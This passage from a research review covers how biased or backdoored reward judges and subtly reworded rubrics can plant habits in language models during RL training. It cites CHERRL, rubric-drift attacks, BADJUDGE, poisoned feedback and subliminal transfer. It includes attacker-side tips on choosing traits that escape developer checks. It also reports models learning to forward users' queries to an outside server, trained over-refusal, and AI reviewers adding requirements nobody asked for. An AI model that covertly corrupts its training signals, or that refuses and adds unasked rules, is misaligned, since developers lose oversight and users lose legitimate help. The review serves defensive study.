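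The 60% is not exact for GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has the same effect as multiplying β by it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a β of 0.01 acts like 0.002, and the penalty weakens further as the attempts become more alike. GRPO's usual penalty also behaves differently from the standard one near the end of training, which changes the formula. When a question has two possible answers and the groups are large, they find that the answer with the higher reward ends up with a share of at least 1 ÷ (1 + β²), or 99.8% at β = 0.04, however small the difference in reward.

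For attempts that differ only in the planted trait, this would put GRPO's final rate near 100%, compared with 60% under the simpler formula. But Vojnovic and Yun leave out clipping, and they describe the point where training would settle, which a real run may never reach.

### A habit has to occur before reward can reinforce it

These formulas all multiply a probability the policy already has, so a behavior with a probability of zero stays at zero. Mroueh proves that, without clipping, GRPO with a yes-or-no reward settles at a success rate above the starting rate, unless the starting rate is zero. In Mroueh's test on school mathematics, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, improved from 21% to 37.5% on average, but its success rate hardly changed on questions it had never answered correctly at the start.

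A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so what matters in practice is whether the trait turns up during training. If 1% of responses show the trait, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one example. At 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does, and a training step with 4,096 responses would usually contain none.

GRPO partly compensates when a trait is rare. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training on a yes-or-no reward increases the success rate p itself, but if the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, it increases 2 arcsin √p instead. That curve is five times steeper at p = 1% than at 50%, so a rare trait gets a stronger push. The push helps only once the trait appears in a group, and the result holds fully only for large groups.

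Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, observed a rare behavior of this kind become much more frequent. They first fine-tuned models on data that included examples teaching them to forward users' questions to an outside server. The fine-tuned models did this in 0 to 0.2% of cases. They then ran ordinary GRPO with clean data and an unaltered reward. Responses that used the server scored higher because it returned correct answers.

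With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the behavior stayed at 0% of training responses for 144 steps, then rose to almost 100% by step 300. The difference in advantage appeared before the behavior became common. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the rise began as early as step 40 and reached about 98%. But the same 600 steps did not amplify the behavior when Lai and colleagues started from a Qwen checkpoint fine-tuned on data with a smaller share of the added examples.

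The experiment shows that much depends on the starting rate, and that a long flat stretch at the start of a run is poor evidence that a habit will not appear later. It does not show that a bonus of 0.05 would have the same effect, because using the server brought a real gain in correctness.

### Training against a judge with a known bias

In normal training, nobody can observe the three parts of the score separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they can. One judge grades each response against the rubric and gives the clean score. A second judge checks only for a chosen trait and returns 1 if it finds the trait and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on

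reward = clean score + 0.5 × trait.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The team trained the policy with GRPO on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and the medical conversations of HealthBench. On each set they rewarded one of four traits at a time, which made eight settings. The traits were certain words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise for the response itself.

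The researchers counted a habit as established when both the average reward exceeded the average clean score by a set amount and the trait appeared in a set share of the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the reward gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common result as the onset. Five of the researchers also labeled 120 responses from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of labels.

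Training produced the trait in six of the eight settings. The last column of the table gives each trained model's score on the benchmark closest to its training tasks. That benchmark is IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct models and HealthBench for the others.

| Training tasks | Rewarded trait | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
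| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | blessing phrases | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | fixed format | none | – | – |

Without any bonus, the same training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six biased models scored lower than that. The three VerInstruct models and the self-praising medical model also scored below the untrained model. The self-praising medical model had the largest drop, 11.3 points compared with training without a bonus.

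Planting would be harder to detect in the other two medical models. They scored slightly higher on HealthBench than before training, and on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat ability, they stayed within 0.4 points of both the untrained model and the cleanly trained one. A developer without a clean run for comparison would have seen a modest improvement in a model that had also acquired a habit someone else had chosen in advance.

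### Why some habits appeared at step 68 and others at step 478

Wang, Hao and colleagues divide a bias's success into two parts. Discoverability is how soon the policy finds the rewarded trait, and exploitability is how fast the trait spreads after that.

They use the odds ratio in the table to explain discoverability. For the first 60 steps, before any habit had taken hold, they divided the odds of the trait among responses with a clean score above 0.5 by its odds among the rest. A ratio below 1 means the trait was more common in poor responses. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and took hold last. When a trait is more common in poor responses, the unbiased part of the reward discourages it, as the condition for sycophancy also implies.

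A trait can also spread because it accompanies good answers. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, the outside server added a recommendation for one maker of 3D printers to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation. Although the reward gave no points for mentioning the brand, how often the model mentioned it on 103 new questions about 3D printers rose from 7% to 68% by training step 380. The increase included answers the model gave without contacting the server.

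CHERRL's own evidence for the odds-ratio account is weaker. Within each set of tasks, the order of onsets matches the order of ratios, but each set has only three runs. When the team repeated two settings with other bonus sizes, the ratios no longer predicted which habit came first. With a bonus of 0.3, the VerInstruct format had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the HealthBench words had a lower ratio, 0.79, and an earlier onset, at step 133. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. Both comparisons are between different sets of tasks, so some other difference between the tasks or traits may outweigh the ratio.

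One such difference is how easily the model can produce the trait, which Wang, Hao and colleagues use to explain exploitability. They asked Qwen3-4B directly for each trait 300 times. It produced the chosen words every time, the blessing phrases in 98.7% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the required format in only 66%. The format was also the only trait that spread slowly after its onset. Because the definition of onset requires a trait to be fairly common already, slow spread also delays the measured onset, which makes onset and spread harder to separate.

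Larger bonuses led to earlier onsets, but less than in proportion to their size. For the HealthBench words, bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 led to onsets at steps 133, 91 and 70. For the VerInstruct format, the same bonuses led to onsets at steps 316, 301 and 262, and the rise from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps with each bonus.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains part of this, because a larger bonus also increases the spread of the rewards. Assume again that the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that one attempt in eight shows the trait. An attempt with the trait then leads an equally good one without it by 1.3 standard deviations of the rewards if the bonus is 0.3, and by 2.6 if the bonus is 1.0, so more than tripling the bonus only doubles the lead.

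### The two habits that never appeared

The model did not pick up blessing phrases when trained on VerInstruct, or the fixed format when trained on HealthBench. In both runs the reward and the clean score stayed close. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the traits were too rare in those tasks, since a model seldom blesses someone who has asked it to follow a list of formatting instructions and seldom answers a complicated medical question in a rigid layout. They expect that much longer training would eventually have produced both traits, but they did not test this.

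Rarity as an explanation fits the theory and results of Lai and colleagues, as well as a comparison within CHERRL. Blessing phrases never appeared on VerInstruct, even with a bonus worth half of a perfect rubric score, but on HealthBench they were the quickest habit to form, at step 68. The starting model, the kind of judge and the bonus were the same, so the difference came from the tasks. Someone planting a criterion would therefore do better to choose a behavior that the model already shows occasionally on the tasks in question than to give an unusual behavior a high weight.

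### From a bonus of 0.5 to one of 0.05

CHERRL's standard bonus is ten times as large as the planted criterion in the bicarbonate rubric, and the smallest bonus tested is six times as large. Anyone reading a rubric would notice a blessing that counted for half as much as everything else combined. The experiment shows that a known bias can become a habit, but not that a bias small enough for a reviewer to miss would become one.

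Under the same assumptions as before, a bonus of 0.05 gives a lead of only 0.25 standard deviations. In the three runs with the HealthBench words, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to the lead. If that pattern held for a bonus of 0.05, the onset would come near step 700. One of CHERRL's VerInstruct runs ended at step 631, so a habit this weakly rewarded might not have appeared before training stopped. This is a rough guess based on three runs and an assumed spread, and the format runs do not follow the pattern. Tied groups late in training could also make the habit develop faster than this estimate suggests.

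A planted bias of 0.05 would be hard to detect with CHERRL's measurements. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, nearly twice the size of the bias. Averaging over thousands of responses could still reveal it, but only if the judge's errors were unrelated to the trait.

The second judge also made the bias unusually easy to learn. It checked only whether one trait was present and added the full bonus whenever it was. A single judge grading twenty criteria at once would probably apply a bias less regularly. The four traits also all concern style or layout. A habit such as recommending a particular drug could affect the honest score in ways that a closing blessing does not.

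Mahmoud and colleagues repeated one of their medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In all three, the share of newly earned credits that the reference panel rejected rose by about 25 points, so greater size did not protect those policies from learning a lenient judge's mistakes. A model's earlier training may matter more. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the printer advertisement that Qwen3-8B had picked up, calling it an attempt to make the model promote a product. However, it still learned to send users' questions to the outside server, which gave it no suspicious text to refuse.

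## Experiments that change only the wording of the rubric

In CHERRL, the bias came from a second judge that added half a point whenever it found the chosen trait. Someone who can edit only the rubric's text can't add a second judge, so the edit has to work through the developer's existing judge and pass the developer's checks. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an edit can change a judge's verdicts and then the policies trained on those verdicts. They kept the judge, questions and responses the same and changed only the rubric's wording.

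They use "rubric" to mean the judge's whole prompt, which contains the criteria, advice on weighing them and the format of the verdict. Their experiment is therefore more like editing the judge prompt than including an extra item among twenty in the rubric for one question.

### Agreement that holds in one place and falls in another

The judge in these experiments picks the better of two responses. Ding and colleagues compare its choices with a fixed reference, here the preference labels that came with each dataset. Let A(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, agrees with the reference. An edit that turns R into R′ causes rubric-induced preference drift if two conditions hold:

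A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

The benchmark is the data on which the developer checks a new rubric before accepting it. The target is other data, on which the developer will use the judge without checking it. The developer tolerates a small loss, ε, and τ is the smallest drop that counts as drift. A developer who looks only at the benchmark would accept the edit.

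To find such edits, Ding and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, repeatedly rewrite the rubric to correct mistakes in a set of examples. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target examples were verdicts that agreed with the reference and that the researchers had labeled as wrong. They told the model only to improve the prompt, without revealing that some labels were reversed. After each round, a program discarded versions that did too badly on the benchmark and kept those that agreed least with the reference on the target. The researchers chose the final version by a similar rule on fresh examples, and the reported results come from another 1,000 pairs per dataset that the search had not used.

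### What happened to the verdicts

The researchers combined five preference datasets into four benchmark-target pairs, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. They searched with Qwen3-14B as the judge, then gave the finished rubrics to two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives Qwen's percentage agreement with the reference and the points the other two judges lost on the target.

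| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark agreement, before → after | Target agreement, before → after | Loss with Gemma | Loss with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 → 52.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 54.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 → 54.7 | 21.7 | 18.8 |
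| Anthropic hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 → 62.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Random guessing would agree with the reference half the time, so on the RMB data the edit made a fairly good judge little better than chance, even though the same rubric looked like an improvement on the benchmark.

Ding and colleagues report three more pairs, on which Qwen lost 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The median loss over all seven pairs is 4.6 points, far below the 27.9-point loss on RMB that later papers quote. Some of the smallest losses may be due to chance. With 1,000 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and scores for the same judge with the same original rubric differ by up to 2.3 points between two of the paper's tables.

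The transfer to other judges is less doubtful, because all eight results in the last two columns are losses. The team also repeated the search with a smaller judge, Gemma-3-12B, and all twelve results on the target data were again losses, from 1.1 to 21.0 points. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, concludes that the weakness is "rubric-driven rather than model-specific". That is mostly right, but the size of the loss also depends on the judge. With the RMB rubric found using Gemma-3-12B, the larger Gemma lost 21.0 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost only 4.2.

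A weak judge may hardly respond to a rubric's wording. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and had a model reverse the meaning of one criterion for each. A judge that follows the text should then reverse its verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 16.8% of responses written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Its verdict also changed in only 37.7% of pairs when the researchers kept the criterion but replaced a response that met it with one that violated it. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria and replacement responses, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

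Stronger judges seem to follow the text much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three recent Claude models grade the same security reports with different checklists. Changing the content of the checklist moved the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to about 96%, while changing the judge usually moved it by a few percentage points. A developer who switches to a stronger judge for more reliable grading may therefore also get one that applies a slanted sentence in the rubric more reliably.

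### A model's preference for the altered rubric

Ding and colleagues also asked a separate language model whether the original or the altered rubric was better designed, without telling it which was which. It chose the altered rubric in all 30 runs in each of the four settings.

This rules out the simplest explanation of the drift, that the search had produced an obviously broken prompt. It is weaker evidence that a careful person would approve the edits. The original helpfulness rubric is one paragraph from an older benchmark, while the altered ones are longer, with headings, principles and a procedure. The evaluating model had instructions to look for clear priorities and a clear decision procedure, so it could have preferred almost any thorough rewrite. In the two helpfulness settings, even rubrics from a random search won every run. Thirty runs on the same two texts also only repeat one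 comparison, and no human reviewer took part.

### From labels to habits

To test whether the drift carries over to a trained model, the researchers took 20,000 existing response pairs from each dataset and had Qwen3-14B label them twice, once with each rubric. They trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO. The policies started from the same model and were trained on the same questions and responses, so any systematic difference between them comes from the wording of the rubric.

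They did this for two of the four settings, with models of about 2 and 8 billion parameters. For harmlessness they chose versions whose makers had removed the safety training, so that earlier training would not hide the effect. Each policy then answered 1,000 new prompts four times, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two policies' selected answers. For the larger models, the table gives the share of comparisons that the policy with the altered labels won. If the wording had made no difference, the share would be about 50%.

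| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The harmlessness policies learned from the rubric in the last row of the first table, which had lowered the judge's score on its target by 7.1 points. This experiment did not test the rubric that had caused the largest drift, a drop of 27.9 points.

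The lowest figure, 23.9%, comes from benchmark prompts, where the altered rubric had agreed with the reference slightly more often than the original rubric had. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that checking a judge uses a fixed set of responses, but training on it changes what the policy writes, so a preference that did no harm among the old responses can do harm among the new ones.

Another possible explanation is that the two rubrics are wrong about equally often but on different pairs. The original harmlessness rubric was wrong on 32.6% of benchmark pairs and the altered one on 30.9%. The labels would be almost identical if the errors fell on nearly all the same pairs, but would differ on 63.5% of the data if they fell on entirely different ones. The first condition in the definition allows either case, because it compares only totals. A developer could learn more by counting how many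 verdicts an edit changes, which requires no human labels.

The comparison between policies also depends on the judge's prompt. Both harmlessness rubrics rank safety above helpfulness, but DeepSeek-V3, which compared the trained policies, was instructed to put fulfilling the request first whenever it was harmless. A policy that refused too much would lose under that rule even if its refusals followed the rubric. The result does not rest on this prompt alone, because the researchers also scored the answers with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and on target prompts the altered policies typically won about 40% of those comparisons too.

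DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the altered rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. Models tend to favor their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges can be over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as passed when the response is their own. That finding does not apply directly here because the responses came from other models. If DeepSeek-V3 favored policies shaped by its own rubrics, this bias would have raised their win rates, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

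The policies acquired two habits. The helpfulness rubric gave more weight to brevity and to doing only what the user asked, and the policy trained on its labels tended to give minimal answers. When a user asked, "yes or no", whether it knew about a certain project, it answered only "Yes", while the control policy added a description. Under the harmlessness rubric, less engagement counted as safer, and the policy trained on its labels declined to say which physical traits people find attractive in a partner.

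These are examples, and the win rates do not measure how often either habit occurred. The first example is debatable, since the user had asked for one word. But each habit follows from what its rubric emphasized, which is better evidence that the rubric caused it than the win rates alone.

Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that replacing the rubric afterward cannot reverse the drift. This is obviously true in one sense, since editing the rubric does not change a model that has already been trained. Ding and colleagues did not test whether more training on labels from the original rubric would remove the habits, and the question remains open.

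### Three attempts to undo the drift

The researchers tried three common safeguards. In the first, they added two or four worked examples of correct verdicts to the judge's prompt, none of them from the target data. In the second, the three judges voted, all using the altered rubric. In the third, the researchers chose again from the same candidate rubrics, but required the rubric to preserve agreement on a second benchmark as well as the first. The table shows percent agreement on the target data, with Qwen3-14B as the judge except in the vote.

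| Target | Original rubric | Altered rubric | With four examples | Vote of three judges | Chosen with a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 61.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Creative writing | 59.1 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 65.0 |

The examples did little for Qwen and had mixed effects on Gemma-3-27B. Four examples recovered 7.3 of the 21.7 points Gemma had lost on RMB, but two examples lowered its score on real-world questions by another 7.1 points. The vote recovered at most 3.7 points. A vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but here all three were given the same slanted text.

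The second benchmark helped the most. It roughly halved Qwen's loss in both helpfulness settings, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it left the other two judges about where they had started. On RMB it did not reduce the 27.9-point loss at all. The rubric chosen there raised agreement on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2% for Qwen and from 80.0% to 91.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The likely reason is that both benchmarks reward a similar idea of a safe answer, which the people who labeled RMB did not share, so adding a second benchmark of the same kind does not reveal the first one's mistake.

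All three tests still assume that nobody checks the judge on the target data, though the attacker had up to 2,000 labeled target pairs to search for and choose rubrics. A developer with 100 labeled target pairs would probably notice the loss on RMB, which is more than four standard errors at that size. The median loss, 4.6 points, would reach two standard errors only with about 1,000 pairs. The attack therefore works best when the developer doesn't know what the judge will grade or has no labels for it.

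### Lower agreement is not a chosen behavior

This experiment searched for any rubric wording that lowered agreement on the target, without aiming for a particular habit such as brevity or refusal. Those habits emerged because they happened to conflict with what the human labelers preferred.

The paper's random search, which wrote rubrics without feedback from the judge, also produced one that reduced agreement on Chatbot Arena questions. That rubric rewards depth and additional context, roughly the opposite of what the searched rubric rewards. Two rubrics can thus lower the same score while training a policy toward different behavior, so the score is not enough to predict what a policy would learn.

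Lower agreement is also not always a fault. The definition measures distance from a reference, and someone still has to decide whether that reference is right. Under the original rubric, Qwen agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters on only about 60% of pairs. A developer who thinks those voters reward padding could adopt the brevity rubric on purpose and consider the drop in agreement an improvement.

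The experiment shows that an editor with no access to the judge's parameters can change a trained model by rewording the rubric, while the usual benchmark check detects no problem. It gives less reason to think that an edit could teach a narrow habit, such as recommending one company's products. It does not show that an attacker can plant a behavior of their choice, because nobody specified the behavior in advance, and general quality fell along with the change, which a developer might notice. The trained models were also small and learned through DPO, so the results do not show what the same edits would do in GRPO with weighted criteria.

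No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Asgari and colleagues come nearest. They call the experiment the closest work to their own, but they study rubrics that nobody was trying to corrupt.

### The same drift without an attacker

Ding and colleagues compare their search attack with simpler ways of rewriting a rubric, which also caused drift. With Qwen as the judge, random search lowered target agreement by 2.1 to 4.7 points. TextGrad, a published method that improves prompts through written feedback, lowered it by 8.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 7.1 for the attack. Rewriting from a few examples, without the later rounds of search, lowered it by 23.9 points on RMB.

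For each of these methods, the researchers picked the final rubric that agreed least with the reference on the target. The method based on a few examples also used the reversed labels. The figures therefore don't prove that ordinary editing is nearly as dangerous as an attack. The random-search result shows how much damage someone can do by choosing the worst of several innocently written drafts.

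A control in which the search used only benchmark data better represents an honest editor. Its target agreement changed by −1.5, −0.9, +2.4 and −4.7 points in the four settings. The first three changes are within the range of chance. In the fourth setting, the control's loss was two-thirds as large as the attack's loss of 7.1 points. The attack usually does much more damage than the control, but the ranges of their effects overlap.

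Asgari and colleagues found larger accidental effects. In their main task, an AI agent inspects a simulated cloud system and reports its security weaknesses, and a judge passes the report only if it meets every item on a checklist. Over four rounds, the team asked Claude models to review hand-written checklists for gaps and ambiguities. Nobody had a hidden aim or gave the revising models false labels.

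With Claude Opus revising, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. The reviewer kept adding requirements the task had never stated, especially advice on how to fix each weakness. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the damage, because one unwarranted check is enough to fail a correct report. Under the weighted sums common in training, a report that failed an added check would lose only part of its score, though the check could still teach a policy to include the advice.

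One of these revisions meets both conditions of the definition almost exactly. Claude Sonnet's second-round revision changed no verdicts on the four systems the team used as a regression test, so it was accepted. On the other eight systems, the revised checklist passed 70.8% of correct reports, down from 95.8%. That 25-point drop is close to the worst result of the deliberate attack, though it measures how many correct reports pass rather than agreement on pairs. It was an exception, since the damaging revisions failed the same test in nine of the ten series.

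The changes consistently went in one direction, but that is poor evidence of intent. Opus, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku all added advice on fixes, because each revised the list toward its own standard for a good report. On two public datasets with human labels, Opus again undid what had been learned from the labels. For example, it removed an exemption for minor errors that the human annotators had been willing to accept, and the share of faithful answers that passed dropped from 71.4% to 48.2% over two rounds.

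The habit that a rubric edit produces is also poor evidence of the edit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes over-refusal in Anthropic's early work on written principles to excessive training, with no change to the principles themselves. An investigator who found a model that refused harmless questions could not tell from the refusals whether someone had edited a rubric, let alone why.

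The researchers present the same drift as an attack in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* and as a failure mode that can arise from natural refinement in the abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Developers also edit rubrics openly to change what a model learns. *RubricOpt* (2026) describes a method in which the model being trained proposes such edits, and recommends testing each one against a matched control, which is the same further training without the edit. This test can show what an edit does to a model, whatever its author intended.

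Evidence of intent would have to come from the history of the edit, because the rewritten rubric would look to a reader like an honest revision. In the attack, the model that rewrote the rubric followed an ordinary request to correct mistakes. The reversed labels on the examples and the rule for choosing among the drafts directed the process toward the attack's aim, and an investigator who kept only the final rubric would have neither.

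## Experiments with judges that carry a hidden preference

Ding and colleagues changed the judge's instructions, but an attacker could instead corrupt the judge model and leave the rubric unchanged. Researchers first studied this kind of attack with human feedback, before judge models were common. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who added a secret word to some prompts and marked the more harmful response as the better one. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger, here the secret word, is present. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. The trained policy became harmful only when about 5% were corrupted, which Rando and Tramèr thought was probably impractical for an attacker. *Can Small-Scale Data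 Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison (2024), an attack in which an annotator flips preference labels, and PoisonBench (2024), a benchmark whose tests include attempts to make a model mention a chosen brand or politician. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack in which the training platform, rather than an annotator, manipulates the comparisons on a topic the attacker chooses.

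### A rare word that earns full marks

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a judge model. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rate answers from 1 to 5, and corrupted 10% of its training examples so it would associate a rare word with the top score. They also trained the model under evaluation to put that word in every answer.

The researchers compared three levels of access. An attacker with minimal access can publish text that may end up in the judge's training data, but can't choose the grades. An attacker with partial access, such as a dishonest annotator, also sets the grades. An attacker with full access, such as someone who publishes a finished judge, also selects which examples to corrupt. The table gives the results for 80 test questions. The last column shows how much of the effect remained after a remedy called model merging.

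| Access | Average score, before → after | Answers given the top score | Top scores after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini rated answers from the same model at about 1.6, so the corrupted judge gave nearly full marks to poor work. In the paper's best-known result, the strongest of the three attackers, which had full access, raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6 by corrupting only 1% of the examples.

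On answers without the trigger, the fully corrupted judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini 45.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% before it was corrupted. A developer who checked only ordinary answers would have noticed nothing. Less conspicuous triggers would have been easier to detect this way. With full access, a trigger based on writing style lowered agreement by 8.7 points, and one based on sentence structure lowered it by 17.5.

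Tong and colleagues also corrupted 10% of the training data of a small model that screens prompts for toxic content. The abstract reports that the model then passed 89% of toxic prompts, but the results table gives 82.9%. In the same table, the rate before the attack is 45.0%, so the backdoor raised it by about 38 percentage points.

Model merging averages the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same base. Tong and colleagues merged their rating judge with one that picks the better of two answers. Both carried the backdoor, yet the merged judge gave no top scores to answers with the trigger, and its agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%. Further training on clean data worked almost as well, with the judge giving top scores to 6.25% of answers with the trigger. With five worked examples in its prompt, the judge still gave top scores to 75% of them.

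Merging takes little compute, and some developers already use it to combine the two grading skills. But it requires a second judge with the same base model, which a developer who downloads a single judge may not have. Merging probably would not remove a preference that both judges inherited from the base model. The experiment also did not test an attacker who expected the merge and prepared for it.

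### From a false score to a trained habit

Tong and colleagues tested only how a backdoored judge evaluates outputs. No later study appears to have trained a language model on the scores of a judge with this kind of backdoor, and there are reasons to doubt that the same backdoor would plant much behavior in the trained model.

If the trigger is a nonsense word in the answer, it would almost never turn up in a group of eight attempts, so the reward would have nothing to reinforce. Tong and colleagues also tried putting the trigger in the rubric, and the judge gave the top score to 67.5% of answers. That would ruin an evaluation, but in GRPO all eight attempts share the same rubric, so the closer the judge comes to giving them all full marks, the less the model learns from the group.

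A trigger can plant a behavior only if it changes which attempts score highest. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the secret word made the reward model score harmful responses above harmless ones, which gave the policy a difference in reward to learn from.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent demonstration of a corrupted reward shaping a policy. It describes BadReward, an attack on reward models for image generators. The clean data held about 45,000 human comparisons, and the researchers set the share of corrupted pairs at 2%. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker cannot choose the labels, only submit pairs of pictures. One picture looks ordinary to people, but the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture of a different subject. The other picture is visibly worse. An annotator who honestly picks the better picture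 therefore trains the reward model to favor that different subject.

Duan and colleagues chose six pairings in advance, such as "CEO" with baldness and "fruit" with strawberries. The corrupted reward models scored the attacker's subject higher in 88% to 100% of test pairs, compared with 8% to 56% for clean ones. The researchers then trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with versions of GRPO and DPO. The attack succeeded in up to 96.88% of generated images.

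This is good evidence that an attacker can get a chosen behavior out of a policy by slightly corrupting its reward model. The result applies only partly to rubric judges. The attacker has to know which image encoder the reward model uses, and text has no obvious equivalent of an invisible change to pixels. Duan and colleagues also did not test whether an AI judge, in place of a human annotator, would prefer the altered pictures. For training with GRPO, they needed subjects that the generator already produced occasionally, as the theory of rare habits predicts, and this condition does apply to rubric judges.

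For language models, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how a reward model can acquire a preference that no one gave it. The starting model used the word "AI" more often in its better answers. Annotators preferred those answers, but their labels did not show whether they preferred the quality or the word. Training with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (an older relative of GRPO) then raised the share of answers containing the word to nearly 100%.

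### Labels from a judge told to love cats

Hidden instructions are easier to add than a backdoor in the parameters, and they might influence the policy even through material unrelated to them. This would be subliminal transfer, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data or scores that do not mention it. Earlier experiments found it in models trained on number lists written by another model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also happens when the student writes the lists and the other model only labels them.

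The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five continuations of each short number sequence. The judge then processed each continuation c twice, once with a system prompt telling it that it loved a certain animal and once with a neutral prompt. Its score was

score(c) = log p(c | loves the animal) − log p(c | neutral),

where p is the probability that the judge would have written those numbers itself. The continuation with the highest score became the "chosen" response and the one with the lowest score became the "rejected" response.

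The researchers used DPO to train one student on up to 30,000 pairs with these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. A control student learned from labels made without the animal prompt. Each student then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about its favorite animal. The first three numeric columns show shifts on the paper's preference scale. The last two show the percentage of questions on which the student trained on the original labels favored the animal more than the student trained on the reversed labels did; 50% would mean no effect.

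| Animal | Original labels against control | Reversed labels against control | Total difference | Questions won, log-probability judge | Questions won, judge that names its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% | 0% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% | 12% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% | 34% |

The labels had a clear effect on the students for cats and lions, but almost none for pandas. According to the abstract, the effect can grow over repeated rounds. With DPO, however, it shrank in the second round for all three animals. It grew only when the students imitated the preferred lists directly.

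The last column is the most relevant to ordinary grading because the judge compared two continuations, which is closer to how developers use judges. It had to name the one that better matched its inner preferences. For all three animals, the student trained on the original labels favored the judge's animal less than the student trained on the reversed labels did, the opposite of what transfer would produce. Both still favored it more than the control student did on most questions. With a judge that the researchers had both fine-tuned and prompted to prefer the animal, the results were stronger for lions (84% of questions) and pandas (62%), but the figure for cats was only 2%.

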